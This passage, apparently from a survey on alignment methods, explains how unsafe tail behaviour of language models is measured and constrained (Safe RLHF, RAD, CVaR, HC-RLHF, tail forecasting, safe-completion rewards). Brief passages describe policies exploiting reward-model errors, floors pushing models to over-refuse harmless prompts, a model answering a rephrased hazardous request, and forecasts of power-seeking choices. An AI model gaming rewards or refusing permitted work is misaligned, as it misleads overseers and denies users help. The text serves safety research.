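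With equal weights, the constraint is even weaker than a limit on the average. The fall in average cost equals the gains minus the losses, so an average that falls by 10 requires gains of at least 10. The starting model's average cost was about 0 and the team set Safe RLHF's limit at −10, so any policy that meets that limit also satisfies RAD's equal-weight constraint. The policy in the example satisfies RAD's constraint but misses the limit, with an average of only −5.8. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee holds only if the losses vanish, and report that the losses typically approach zero as training converges.

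On the BeaverTails test prompts, the cost model classified 55 percent of the starting model's responses and 93 percent of Safe RLHF's as safe. The table compares the RAD versions with Safe RLHF. A positive difference means the RAD version has the lower cost, and the ± figures are standard deviations across seeds. The last column gives wins and losses on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts; the rest are ties.

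| RAD weighting | Safe responses | Difference in average cost | Difference with its own weighting | HarmBench wins / losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | +7.92 ± 11.23 | +7.92 ± 11.23 | 38.0% / 39.8% |
| Single quantile | 88% | −66.06 ± 46.66 | −2.95 ± 10.93 | 39.6% / 31.8% |
| Linear | 94% | −7.33 ± 7.63 | −0.49 ± 11.59 | 34.2% / 28.9% |
| Power | 96% | −3.50 ± 6.34 | +9.45 ± 8.67 | 30.4% / 20.7% |
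| Exponential | 96% | +8.18 ± 11.04 | +22.16 ± 10.04 | 28.0% / 19.9% |
| Wang | 96% | +5.74 ± 5.00 | +27.91 ± 14.99 | 24.7% / 25.5% |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 97% | −12.54 ± 2.80 | +56.61 ± 10.39 | 28.6% / 24.9% |

The weighted differences use different scales, so their signs are more informative than their sizes.

The CVaR version is a clear published case in which the average favors the model that gives more unsafe responses. It has a higher average cost than Safe RLHF and a lower win rate under the reward model, so a plot of average harmlessness against helpfulness, with helpfulness measured by win rate, would show Safe RLHF ahead on both axes. Yet the CVaR version gave unsafe responses to 3 percent of the prompts, compared with 7 percent for Safe RLHF, and its worst tenth of responses was less harmful. Its higher average cost must come from the other 90 percent, where Safe RLHF's responses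 score as even safer.

Of the other versions, those with equal weights and a single quantile produced fewer safe responses than Safe RLHF, and their shares of safe responses varied across seeds by 5 and 10 percentage points, respectively. The linear version produced slightly more safe responses than Safe RLHF but was no better on either measure of cost. The experiment is therefore better evidence for putting extra weight on the tail than for constraining the whole distribution.

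All the figures except the HarmBench results come from the cost model that also guided training, so they could include its mistakes. On HarmBench, an independent judge, GPT-4o-mini, picked the less harmful response in each pair. The CVaR version beat Safe RLHF only slightly more often than it lost, by a margin smaller than the variation across seeds. The power and exponential versions had larger leads. The single-quantile version also won more often than it lost, although the cost model had rated it the worst of the seven.

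### The worst of what?

RAD pools the responses to all prompts and defines the tail as the worst of them. Other methods define the tail differently, so two papers can both report better tail performance but measure different things.

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha et al., 2025) focuses training on the lowest-scoring responses in each batch. Training starts with the full batch, so that the model also learns from successful responses, and gradually drops the better ones until only the worst fraction remains. In one test, GPT-2 had to finish movie reviews in a positive tone, a simple stand-in for avoiding harmful text. On the most negative prompts, its average sentiment score was −0.44 (standard deviation 0.51) after this training and −1.16 (standard deviation 0.37) after ordinary RLHF. The training also made the model's continuations less toxic on the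 hardest prompts in two toxicity datasets.

These are averages over responses to difficult prompts, so they do not show how bad the worst responses were. A poor response could also score highly. One prompt calls a film awful and its plot stupid, and the risk-averse model then praises the acting and promises to watch the film over and over. This reversal earns a better sentiment score even though the review no longer makes sense.

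In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) define the tail separately for each prompt. They average the scores of the worst share of possible responses to each prompt (its CVaR), then average the CVaRs over all prompts. This detects prompts that usually get a safe answer but occasionally a terrible one, though it can miss a rare prompt that always gets a terrible answer. If one prompt in 100 always gets a response that scores −10 and the others always get 8, the average CVaR is 7.82, the same as the ordinary average score. Pooling the responses from all prompts and averaging the worst 5 percent would give 4.4.

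Liu and colleagues trained one model that lets the user choose the share when requesting a response. They also trained separate models for fixed shares, and their results show how much a broad average can hide. The following results are for Pythia-70M, which has 70 million parameters, on safety prompts. Higher scores are better.

| Training target | Average over worst 80% | Average over worst 20% |
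|---|---|---|
| Worst 90% | 8.74 | 5.57 |
| Worst 10% | 9.14 | 8.48 |
| Adjustable model | 9.19 | 8.54 |

The first two models differ by 0.40 on the broad average and by 2.91 on the worst fifth. Training on the worst responses improved both figures, so improving the worst responses doesn't always make typical ones worse.

The cost model that produced these scores also guided the training. As a check, Liu and colleagues had a separate language model, Gemma 4 31B, rate responses for safety. It slightly favored models trained for one specific share over the adjustable model, preferring them in 52 to 56 percent of comparisons on the safety prompts. The researchers acknowledge that human evaluation would still be valuable, because a learned scorer may give higher scores for superficial improvements.

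A developer can also limit tail risk without retraining the model. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts with a set of prompts and several responses to each. People and an automatic scorer both rate how harmful each response is. For a given cutoff, the method keeps only the responses that the scorer rates below it, takes the worst human rating among them for each prompt, and calculates the CVaR of those ratings across prompts. It then chooses the highest cutoff for which a cautious estimate of the CVaR stays within the developer's limit. When a user sends a prompt, the system samples responses until one scores below the cutoff.

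The method sets an absolute limit, whereas RAD only requires an improvement on the starting model. It also doesn't need an accurate automatic scorer, because the human ratings determine the cutoff. With a poor scorer, the system discards more good responses and so has to sample more. In tests with Llama 2 7B, the method kept the CVaR of toxicity within the limit on new prompts. However, the "human" ratings came from a toxicity classifier and the automatic scores from a deliberately biased version of it, so the experiment did not test how well the method handles real disagreement among people. The guarantee applies to large samples and to prompts from the same distribution as the rated ones. The method counts a refusal as harmless, so a system could meet the limit by refusing too often.

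### A Pareto front with failures on one axis

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, point out that ordinary reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad response only when the model produces one. As the model improves, this happens less often, so the rare bad responses that remain receive less and less correction. Their method, RePULSe, trains a second model to produce responses that score badly but that the main model might still give, and trains the main model to make those responses less likely.

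In a small experiment, DistilGPT2 continued the phrase "This man is a" with at most two tokens. With so few possible outputs, the researchers could calculate the exact probability of an offensive word. All the methods reached almost the same average reward, but RePULSe made offensive words much less likely, a difference that comparing average rewards alone would have missed.

Zhao and colleagues then trained models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial prompts. They drew a Pareto front with average return on one axis and the probability of a bad response on the other. The return includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. RePULSe extended the front at low probabilities of a bad response. They reached similar conclusions when they replaced that probability with CVaR.

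This front partly addresses the objection to Pareto comparisons, because it shows rare failures directly and lets a reader choose how many to accept in return for a higher average. The results still depend on the scorer, since Zhao and colleagues counted a response as bad when the training reward model scored it below a cutoff. They chose a strict cutoff after reading examples, which avoided many false alarms but missed some bad responses. They also gave every method the same number of samples, which left RePULSe with half as many updates to the main model. They expect this to hurt RePULSe more when training stops well before the model converges. They have not yet tested the method on frontier models.

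Rare responses can also distort the other axis by inflating the average reward. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) study reward models that give a few responses extremely high scores. Suppose the starting policy gives a response with a score above M with probability e^(−√M). To raise the average reward by about 1, a new policy could give responses that score 100 an extra 1 percent of the time, at a KL divergence of about 0.04. Or it could give responses that score 10,000 an extra 0.01 percent of the time, at a divergence of about 0.009. The more extreme the error, the less the usual KL penalty discourages the policy from exploiting it. Zhang and colleagues propose a penalty based on Rényi divergence, which grows faster when a policy makes very unlikely responses more common.

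### What a test set can detect

A failure axis is only as good as the sample behind it. If a model fails once in 10,000 responses, the chance that 500 independent test responses include no failure is

(1 − 1/10,000)^500 ≈ 0.95

The model would therefore have a perfect record on most test sets of this size. CVaR doesn't help, because it averages the worst 5 percent of the sample, and a failure that never appears in the sample cannot affect that average.

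If a model produces no failures in n responses, the 95 percent upper confidence limit p on its failure rate satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n. For 500 responses, the limit is about 0.6 percent, or 6,000 failures per million responses.

| Test responses | Chance of missing a 1-in-10,000 failure | Highest plausible rate after no failures, per million |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95% | 6,000 |
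| 2,000 | 82% | 1,500 |
| 10,000 | 37% | 300 |
| 30,000 | 5% | 100 |

Comparing two models requires even more data. If one fails once in 1,000 responses and the other twice, a study would need about 23,500 responses from each model for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 percent significance level. Their positions on the failure axis of a plot based on 500 prompts would mostly reflect luck.

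These calculations assume the judge makes no mistakes. If it detects only half of the failures, the upper limit for 500 responses doubles to about 1.2 percent. False alarms are a bigger problem when failures are rare. A judge that wrongly flags one safe response in 1,000 would flag about 10 safe responses out of 10,000, along with the single real failure. People would then have to check about 11 responses, which is still much easier than reading all 10,000.

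Many deployed models answer far more prompts than any test includes. A model that gives a billion responses a day and fails on one in a million would fail 1,000 times a day. A small test can be adequate for common and mild failures but provides little evidence about rare and severe ones.

### Making rare failures easier to observe

Researchers can get more information from a limited number of responses by deliberately producing more failures and then correcting for having done so. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a form of importance sampling, in which researchers alter a model's internal activations to create a less safe version of it. They collect responses from the unsafe version and weight each one by

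probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe model

Suppose the original model gives a particular harmful response with probability 1 in 100,000, and the unsafe model gives it with probability 1 in 100. The response would appear about 10 times in 1,000 samples from the unsafe model. Each appearance would count as 0.001 of a failure, because the original model is 1,000 times less likely to produce it. The estimate is therefore 0.01 failures per 1,000 responses, which matches the original model's true rate. Observing 10 failures directly would take about a million responses from the original model.

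Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, search for severe behavior in stages. Their method, RareTrap, starts with random prompts, keeps those that produce the most extreme responses, and explores similar prompts for still more extreme ones. If a tenth of the prompts pass each of three successive thresholds, the overall probability is

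0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

The team used this method to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive responses, with as few as 200 evaluations. They tested ten open-weight models and, for long responses, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Since the method needs only prompts and responses, outside researchers can use it on commercial models. However, the prompts are artificial token sequences, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the probabilities are for comparing models under controlled conditions, not for estimating how often the behavior occurs in real use.

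Adversarial testing can find a prompt that makes a model fail, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary users will send such a prompt. If a behavior is dangerous enough, one example may justify a fix, but comparing failure rates still requires a defined population of prompts.

Estimates of rare failures also need careful evaluation. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that an underestimate can miss a real failure mode, while an overestimate can create false alarms or waste effort on audits. The probabilities also span many orders of magnitude. An error of 0.001 hardly matters if the true probability is 0.2, but it is a thousandfold error if the true probability is one in a million.

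### Forecasting failures from small samples

Counting failures ignores how close a model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead measures each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to that prompt shows the unwanted behavior. Two models might both pass a test without a failure, even if one has a 1 percent chance of failing on its worst prompt and the other has a one-in-a-billion chance. Researchers can calculate these probabilities from the model's token probabilities or estimate them by sampling many responses to the same prompt.

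The method converts each elicitation probability p to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

and assumes that among the highest-scoring prompts, the share S of prompts with a score above ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to predict the highest score among many more prompts. The worst of n prompts should score about −(log n + b)/a.

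Suppose the fitted line gives an elicitation probability p of 0.1 percent for the worst prompt in 100 and 1 percent for the worst in 1,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts then multiplies −log p by two thirds, which gives the following forecasts.

| Number of prompts | Forecast for the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 12.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 25.5% |

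In this case, a test with one response to each of 1,000 prompts might well contain no failures, but the forecast is that at least one of a million prompts would produce a failure about a quarter of the time.

The team also forecast the chance of at least one failure across all prompts, which can be high even if each prompt is unlikely to cause one. If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous response, the chance of at least one such response is about 63 percent.

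To test the forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated many requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes little compute but misses harmful answers worded differently. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst result among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of 10 of the true probability 86 percent of the time. Across all test sizes, forecasts were that close 72 percent of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some missed by much more. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all scores.

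In a smaller experiment, the team sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword from the harmful instructions. In 75 percent of cases, the method correctly predicted whether any prompt would succeed more than half the time. Its forecasts of power-seeking and other misaligned choices in multiple-choice questions were off by an average of 5 percentage points, though a model may act differently outside such questions.

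The forecasts assume that the tail continues in a straight line and that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as test prompts. The second assumption is especially doubtful for misuse, because attackers change their prompts when their first attempts fail. With only ten points, the line can also vary considerably between test sets. Jones and colleagues tested the method up to a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, but a developer going from thousands of test prompts to billions in deployment would be extrapolating much further.

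Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that the forecasts can fail badly on real prompts. They used prompts with a toxicity label from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, and measured the probability that a model's response begins with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example with a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability for Qwen3-0.6B in a larger set of only 2,050 prompts, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

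They attribute such errors to the shape of the tail and to kinds of prompts missing from the test set. Suppose one prompt in 100 million reliably makes a model comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would have a 99 percent chance of including no such prompt, while a deployment of 10 billion would include about 100. If scores on ordinary prompts are unrelated to how the model handles this kind of prompt, extrapolating from them cannot predict the failures.

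Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning a model so that its failures are easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a larger simulated deployment, use the test set to forecast failures in the deployment, and train the model to reduce the forecast's error. A model could make the forecast accurate by becoming as dangerous as predicted, so they allow only updates that lower a prompt's risk score. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, the method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and lowered the worst-case risk about as much as training directly against that risk. But the simulated deployment has to include the rare kinds of prompt that matter, and developers can't include attacks they have never seen.

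## Minimum safety floors in training and in scoring

Developers who forecast how often a model will fail still have to decide what failure rate is acceptable, which they can do by setting a safety floor. When a cost model measures harm, the floor becomes a maximum score, because higher scores mean more harm.

A floor can apply to the average, to the share of failures or to every response. In the earlier example, model A scores 8 for harmlessness on 98 percent of its responses and −10 on the rest. Its average of 7.64 would pass a floor of 7. But because 2 percent of its responses score below 0, it would fail a rule that allows at most 1 percent to do so, as well as a rule that allows none. A rule that allows no failures is the hardest to verify, because no finite sample can confirm that a model will never break it.

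### Limits on average cost

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, began by requiring that no response to any prompt have a cost above 0. They considered this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning and limited the average cost instead:

maximize E[r(x, y)] subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ τ

Here, r is the helpfulness reward, c is the cost, and τ is the highest average cost the developer allows. The new rule is much weaker. With τ = 0, the rule allows one response with a cost of 9 if nine others each have a cost of −1.

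A limit on cost also needs a zero point that separates safe responses from unsafe ones, which comparisons between responses cannot supply. Dai and colleagues therefore had crowdworkers label each response as safe or unsafe, as well as compare them. A response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violations and self-harm. Training then pushed the cost model's scores above 0 for unsafe responses and below 0 for safe ones.

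During training, a multiplier λ combines the two scores. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives the combined objective as the average of

r(x, y) − λ(c(x, y) − τ)

The multiplier is the price of one point of cost, measured in helpfulness. The algorithm raises it when the average cost is above the limit and lowers it when the average is below:

ln λ_new = ln λ + α × λ × (average cost − τ)

The step size α was 0.04 in the later training rounds. Harmlessness gets a share λ/(1 + λ) of the total weight, so λ = 1 means equal weights. Starting from λ = 1, one update with the average cost 5 points above the limit raises λ to 1.22 and the share to 55 percent, while one update at 5 points below lowers λ to 0.82 and the share to 45 percent. Ten updates in a row at 5 points below would reduce the share to 24 percent.

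Dai and colleagues compared this with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. As judged by GPT-4, very high and very low weights improved results on one goal but worsened them on the other, and even the moderate weights did worse than Safe RLHF. In principle, a fixed weight equal to the multiplier's final value leads to the same best policy. Safe RLHF probably did better because it found a suitable weight automatically and changed it as training progressed.

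The team trained Alpaca-7B, an early open model, in three rounds and added new adversarial prompts from the second round on. Crowdworkers judged 53.08 percent of the starting model's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45 percent of the final model's. They also preferred the final model for helpfulness, by 364 Elo points. The starting model was unusually easy to improve because its harmful response rate was so high. Even so, about one response in 40 was still harmful after the final round, which used an average cost limit of −3. Because a model can meet an average limit while some of its responses remain harmful, Chittepu and colleagues proposed RAD, which constrains the whole cost distribution.

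Other methods have the same goal. SafeDPO uses supervised learning, and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a method that applies the trade-off while the model generates a response, without changing the model's parameters.

### A limit that the model already meets

A model can meet a limit on average cost before safety training begins. The starting model in the GAPO experiments had an average cost of −1.78 on PKU-SafeRLHF, which satisfies a limit of 0, yet about 31 percent of its responses were harmful.

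Li and colleagues found that Safe RLHF barely raised this model's average harmlessness, while GAPO raised it considerably. They suspect that the weight on harmlessness "decreases rapidly" when a model is close to meeting the limit, so training stops making it safer.

A limit is partly meant to let training concentrate on helpfulness once a model meets the safety requirement. A developer who wants more safety has to set a stricter limit, as Dai and colleagues did after their first round, when they lowered theirs from 0 to −3. A limit that allows 31 percent of responses to be harmful is too lenient.

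A lenient limit doesn't fully explain the result, however. If training had shifted most of the weight to helpfulness, the model should have become very helpful, but the first version of GAPO was more helpful and had a lower average cost. It was therefore a better solution to Safe RLHF's optimization problem. The training itself may have been at fault. Agnihotri's dissertation, *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, notes that methods with multipliers often satisfy their constraints only weakly or oscillate during training.

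### Floors on secondary goals

A developer can use a floor to find policies that weighted sums miss, such as policy D in the earlier example, which averaged 0.70 on both helpfulness and harmlessness. A developer who requires harmlessness of at least 0.65 and then picks the most helpful policy will choose D, because A is below the floor and B is less helpful.

Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, base a training method on this idea. Their method, MOPO, maximizes one primary goal and sets a minimum for each of the others:

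maximize P(primary goal) subject to P(goal k) ≥ bₖ for every secondary goal k

P is the probability that a rater judging by that goal prefers the new policy's response to one from the policy that produced the training data. The objective also includes the usual penalty for moving away from a reference policy. Training with several values of bₖ produces a front.

Agnihotri and colleagues object to preference vectors partly because it is hard to know what a request for "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" means. Their floors are easier to interpret. With b = 0.6 for harmlessness, raters must prefer the new responses to the older policy's at least 60 percent of the time. But if the older policy gave dangerous answers, slightly less dangerous ones could pass.

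Estimates from a finite dataset can also make a policy appear to meet a floor that it misses. MOPO therefore applies the floor to a pessimistic estimate, which gives extra weight to the responses that do worst on the secondary goal.

The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows the right thresholds in practice. At regular intervals, their algorithm resets each floor to a fraction of what an earlier version of the policy achieved. If that fraction is 0.9 and the earlier version achieved 0.60, the new floor is 0.54. If the policy then falls to 0.54, the next floor is 0.486, and if it falls to that floor, the following one is 0.437. The schedule prevents sudden losses but permits a gradual decline, so a developer with a firm safety requirement would also need a fixed minimum.

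In tests with open reward models, MOPO usually matched or beat the older methods. With the OpenChat 3.5 model, it averaged 0.43 on helpfulness and 0.41 on harmlessness, while the best scores among the older methods were 0.40 and 0.37. In a test with another model and humor as a third goal, MOPO was the most helpful of the multi-objective methods, but a method called PARM scored higher on harmlessness (0.23, compared with 0.17 for MOPO). These results are averages, so they don't show how many responses were harmful.

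### A high-confidence limit

A model can also appear to meet an average limit because of a lucky sample. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method called HC-RLHF. The developer chooses a probability δ, such as 10 percent, and the method is designed so that the chance of returning a model that violates the limit is at most δ.

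HC-RLHF first divides the prompts into a training set and a safety test set. It trains a model under a deliberately pessimistic version of the cost limit, which leaves a margin for sampling error. The model then answers the m prompts in the safety test, and the cost model scores the answers. From the average and the standard deviation s of these costs, the method calculates an upper confidence bound:

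average cost + t × s/√m

The factor t comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on δ. The method returns the model if the bound is at or below τ, and "No Solution Found" otherwise.

Suppose the test has 4,000 responses whose costs have a standard deviation of 10, the limit is 0, and δ is 10 percent. The margin t × s/√m is then about 0.20. A model with an average cost of −0.30 passes, but one with an average of −0.15 fails even though its measured average is below the limit.

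The guarantee applies to the model's average cost, so it doesn't limit the chance of a harmful response. If 95 percent of a model's responses have a cost of −2 and the other 5 percent are harmful, with a cost of 10, the average is −1.4. The model would pass this test almost every time.

A similar test could limit the failure rate directly by accepting a model only if the upper confidence limit on its share of harmful responses is low enough. This calculation needs the binomial distribution, because the t-test formula would give a margin of error of zero when the sample contains no failures.

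The guarantee for average cost also assumes, among other things, that the sample average is approximately normally distributed. This is reasonable for large samples but less so if a few responses have enormous costs. When costs have known upper and lower limits, Hoeffding's inequality can replace the t-test and avoid this assumption.

Another assumption is that users send the same mix of prompts as in the safety test. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that people may rephrase requests to avoid detection, and that harmful prompts rare during training may become common.

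HC-RLHF also treats the cost model's scores as correct. Unlike Safe RLHF, it trains the cost model only on comparisons, without labels that mark responses as safe or unsafe. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, so a limit of 0 on the average cost has no fixed meaning, even if the developer is confident that the model meets it.

The experiments support the statistical part of the guarantee. In 30 trials with δ set to 10 percent, every model that HC-RLHF returned met the limit on a large separate dataset. Thirty successes are just enough to conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that the method fails less than 10 percent of the time. Every candidate passed its safety test, so the trials did not show whether the test can reject an unsafe model. The team also ran both methods once at each of five limits. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12.

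If HC-RLHF finds no solution, the outcome counts as safe under the theorem, because the method has not returned an unsafe model. The developer still has to use some model, and the existing one could be more harmful than the rejected one.

### Rules for individual responses

A developer can also build a safety threshold into the reward for each response. *Llama 2* (2023) describes an early example from Meta, which used separate reward models for safety and helpfulness. The reward was the safety score if that score was below 0.15 or if Meta had tagged the prompt as likely to produce unsafe responses. Otherwise, the reward was the helpfulness score.

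On Meta's safety test set, 89 percent of the responses below the cutoff were unsafe, but only 55 percent of all unsafe responses fell below it. On untagged prompts, the other 45 percent would have been rewarded for helpfulness alone. The tags gave some protection against this, but training gave no credit for helpfulness on tagged prompts, so a bare refusal could receive a higher reward than a useful and safe answer.

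OpenAI's safe-completion training avoids this by rewarding both qualities at once. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5. The reward is

helpfulness × safety

Both scores range from 0 to 1. A response with a severe violation gets a safety score of 0 and receives no reward, while a milder violation reduces the reward. A response can count as helpful if it completes the task or if it declines clearly and suggests a good alternative.

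Earlier OpenAI models learned mainly when to refuse, and slight rewording could change their decision. Yuan and colleagues give two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. OpenAI's o3 fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that sounded more suspicious. GPT-5 withheld the details even when the request read like an engineering exercise, but it referred the user to safety standards and offered to write a checklist for equipment suppliers.

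Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training. The model with safe-completion training was safer on requests that could have a legitimate or harmful purpose, and about as safe as the other on clearly benign and clearly malicious requests.

Multiplying the scores still allows some trade-offs. Thresholded lexicographic ordering, a rule from multi-objective reinforcement learning, is stricter. It ranks the objectives by priority and sets a threshold for every objective except the last. With safety first and helpfulness second, two responses are compared on

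min(safety, threshold)

and helpfulness matters only if they tie. All responses above the safety threshold tie, so the most helpful of them wins. If no response reaches the threshold, the safest one wins.

The table applies these rules to four invented responses to a question about a dangerous chemical. The lexicographic ranking uses a safety threshold of 0.90.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Average of the two | Llama 2, untagged | Llama 2, tagged | Product | Lexicographic rank |
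|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4 |
| Overview with one risky detail | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 3 |
| General overview | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 1 |
| Bare refusal | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 2 |

The average, the product and the Llama 2 rule for untagged prompts rank the overview with the risky detail first. The Llama 2 rule for tagged prompts ranks the refusal first, and only the lexicographic rule ranks the general overview first. The product would also rank the general overview first if the safety model scored the risky detail below about 0.63.

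The lexicographic rule also has a drawback, because a response with a safety score of 0.89 always loses to one with 0.90, even if the first is excellent and the second is useless.

None of these rules guarantees that a trained model never gives an unsafe response, because reinforcement learning still maximizes an average. With the product rule, a model that earns 0.80 on 98 percent of its responses and 0 on the other 2 percent averages 0.784, which beats a model that earns 0.75 every time, even if the zeros are severe failures. A developer could try to enforce a lexicographic order by adding 10 to the reward of every safe response. Any safe response would then beat any unsafe one, but a model could still earn a higher average reward by being unsafe on another 1 percent of its responses if its average helpfulness rose by more than 0.1.

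### How a floor changes the ranking of two fronts

A researcher can apply a floor to finished policies even if it played no part in training. Suppose front X contains policies with helpfulness and harmlessness scores of (9, 2) and (6, 4), and front Y contains policies with scores of (4, 6) and (2, 7). From a reference point of (0, 0), the hypervolumes are

X: 9 × 2 + 6 × (4 − 2) = 30

Y: 4 × 6 + 2 × (7 − 6) = 26

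X is ahead. If the developer requires a harmlessness of at least 5, the reference point moves to (0, 5). Neither policy on X qualifies, so X has a hypervolume of 0. Y has

4 × (6 − 5) + 2 × (7 − 6) = 6

The published reference points described earlier were below every candidate, so they could not exclude a policy in this way. The next table shows what happens at other floors and gives the helpfulness of the most helpful policy that meets each one.

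| Harmlessness floor | Hypervolume of X | Hypervolume of Y | Most helpful on X | Most helpful on Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 26 | 9 | 4 |
| 1 | 21 | 22 | 9 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 14 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 6 | None | 4 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | None | 2 |

Y overtakes X in hypervolume at a floor of 0.8, although both policies on X still meet that floor. Moving the reference point therefore changes how much credit the remaining policies get for harmlessness, as well as excluding unsafe ones. A developer who needs a harmlessness of 1 and otherwise wants the most helpful policy should choose X, even though Y has the larger hypervolume. At a floor of 7, Y has a hypervolume of 0 even though one of its policies exactly meets the floor. The last two columns are more useful than hypervolume for choosing a single policy.

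*APEX* (2026) reports an example from image generation. Its hypervolume measure multiplies a model's improvements over the original model on four scores, and a decline on any of them makes the total zero. One model, trained only to produce legible text, raised text accuracy from 0.59 to 0.92 but received a hypervolume of 0.00 because its aesthetic score fell from 5.39 to 5.32 and its image quality score from 4.07 to 4.06. The rule exposed a lopsided improvement, but it would also have given a zero for the 0.01 drop alone, which could be noise in a single training run.

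Yuan and colleagues apply a floor to each response when they evaluate safe completions. A grader first marks each response as safe or unsafe, and only safe responses count toward the helpfulness average. Dangerous instructions therefore cannot raise a model's helpfulness score, but excluding them can make a less safe model look more helpful. Suppose two models give the same excellent answers, worth 4 points each, to 80 easy prompts. On 20 harder prompts, one model gives safe but limited answers worth 2 points each, and the other gives unsafe answers. The safe model averages 3.6 for helpfulness, and the unsafe model averages 4.0 because its 20 unsafe answers are excluded. To interpret the helpfulness score, readers need the share of safe responses, which Yuan and colleagues report separately.

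### Where to put the threshold

One objection to floors is that their thresholds are arbitrary, especially when they apply to scores from a reward model. For example, Dai and colleagues changed their threshold from 0 to −3, but few people outside the project could say how much safer a cost of −3 is. A limit on the share of harmful responses is easier to understand and debate. Weighted sums also involve arbitrary choices, because the weights determine how much harm a gain in helpfulness can justify.

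The same percentage can still be strict on one set of prompts and lenient on another. Suppose a developer requires at least 85 percent of responses to be harmless. Of the seven models in the earlier table of GAPO results, only the one trained solely for harmlessness qualifies on PKU-SafeRLHF. On HH-RLHF, both versions of GAPO and Fast RL qualify too. Developers therefore need to state which prompts a threshold applies to.

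The PKU-SafeRLHF result also shows how a floor can lead to over-refusal, because the only model that qualifies refuses most prompts. When the limit is on average cost, refusing harmless prompts can also offset harmful answers. Suppose a model answers ten prompts, with a cost of 10 for one harmful answer and −1 for each of the other nine. Its average cost is 0.1, just above a limit of 0. If it refuses one of the harmless prompts and the cost model assigns that refusal a cost of −3, the average falls to −0.1. The model now meets the limit, but it still gives the harmful answer and is less useful than before.

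A limit on the share of harmful responses removes this incentive, because refusing an innocent question cannot offset a harmful answer. Developers can also set a floor for helpfulness, such as answering 98 percent of clearly harmless requests. Better refusals help too, and *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that keeps a model's decision to refuse but adds an explanation and constructive alternatives.

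Another objection is that a pass or fail result hides differences between the policies that pass. Under a harmlessness floor of 5, policies that score 6 and 7 look equally safe. A floor can also exaggerate small differences near the threshold. If the floor is 80 percent harmless responses on PKU-SafeRLHF, GAPO passes and Fast RL fails by 0.21 percentage points, or about 17 of 8,210 responses, which is well within sampling error. Reporting the measured rates and their uncertainty solves most of this problem, and researchers can then use a Pareto front to compare the policies that clearly meet the floor.

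The hardest problem is that the scorer's errors can change whether a model meets the floor. Dai and colleagues' cost models correctly classified 85 to 96 percent of responses as safe or unsafe. If a classifier were right 86 percent of the time for both safe and unsafe responses, a perfectly safe model would appear to give harmful responses 14 percent of the time. It would fail a 5 percent limit unless it learned to avoid the safe responses that the classifier misjudges, which is another way a floor can encourage refusals.

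Failing to detect unsafe responses lets unsafe models pass. The Llama 2 cutoff caught 55 percent of unsafe responses, so if a model's true failure rate were 10 percent, the cutoff would detect failures in only about 5.5 percent of its responses. A stricter threshold would catch more unsafe responses but also reject more safe ones.

If developers know a classifier's error rates, they can correct for them:

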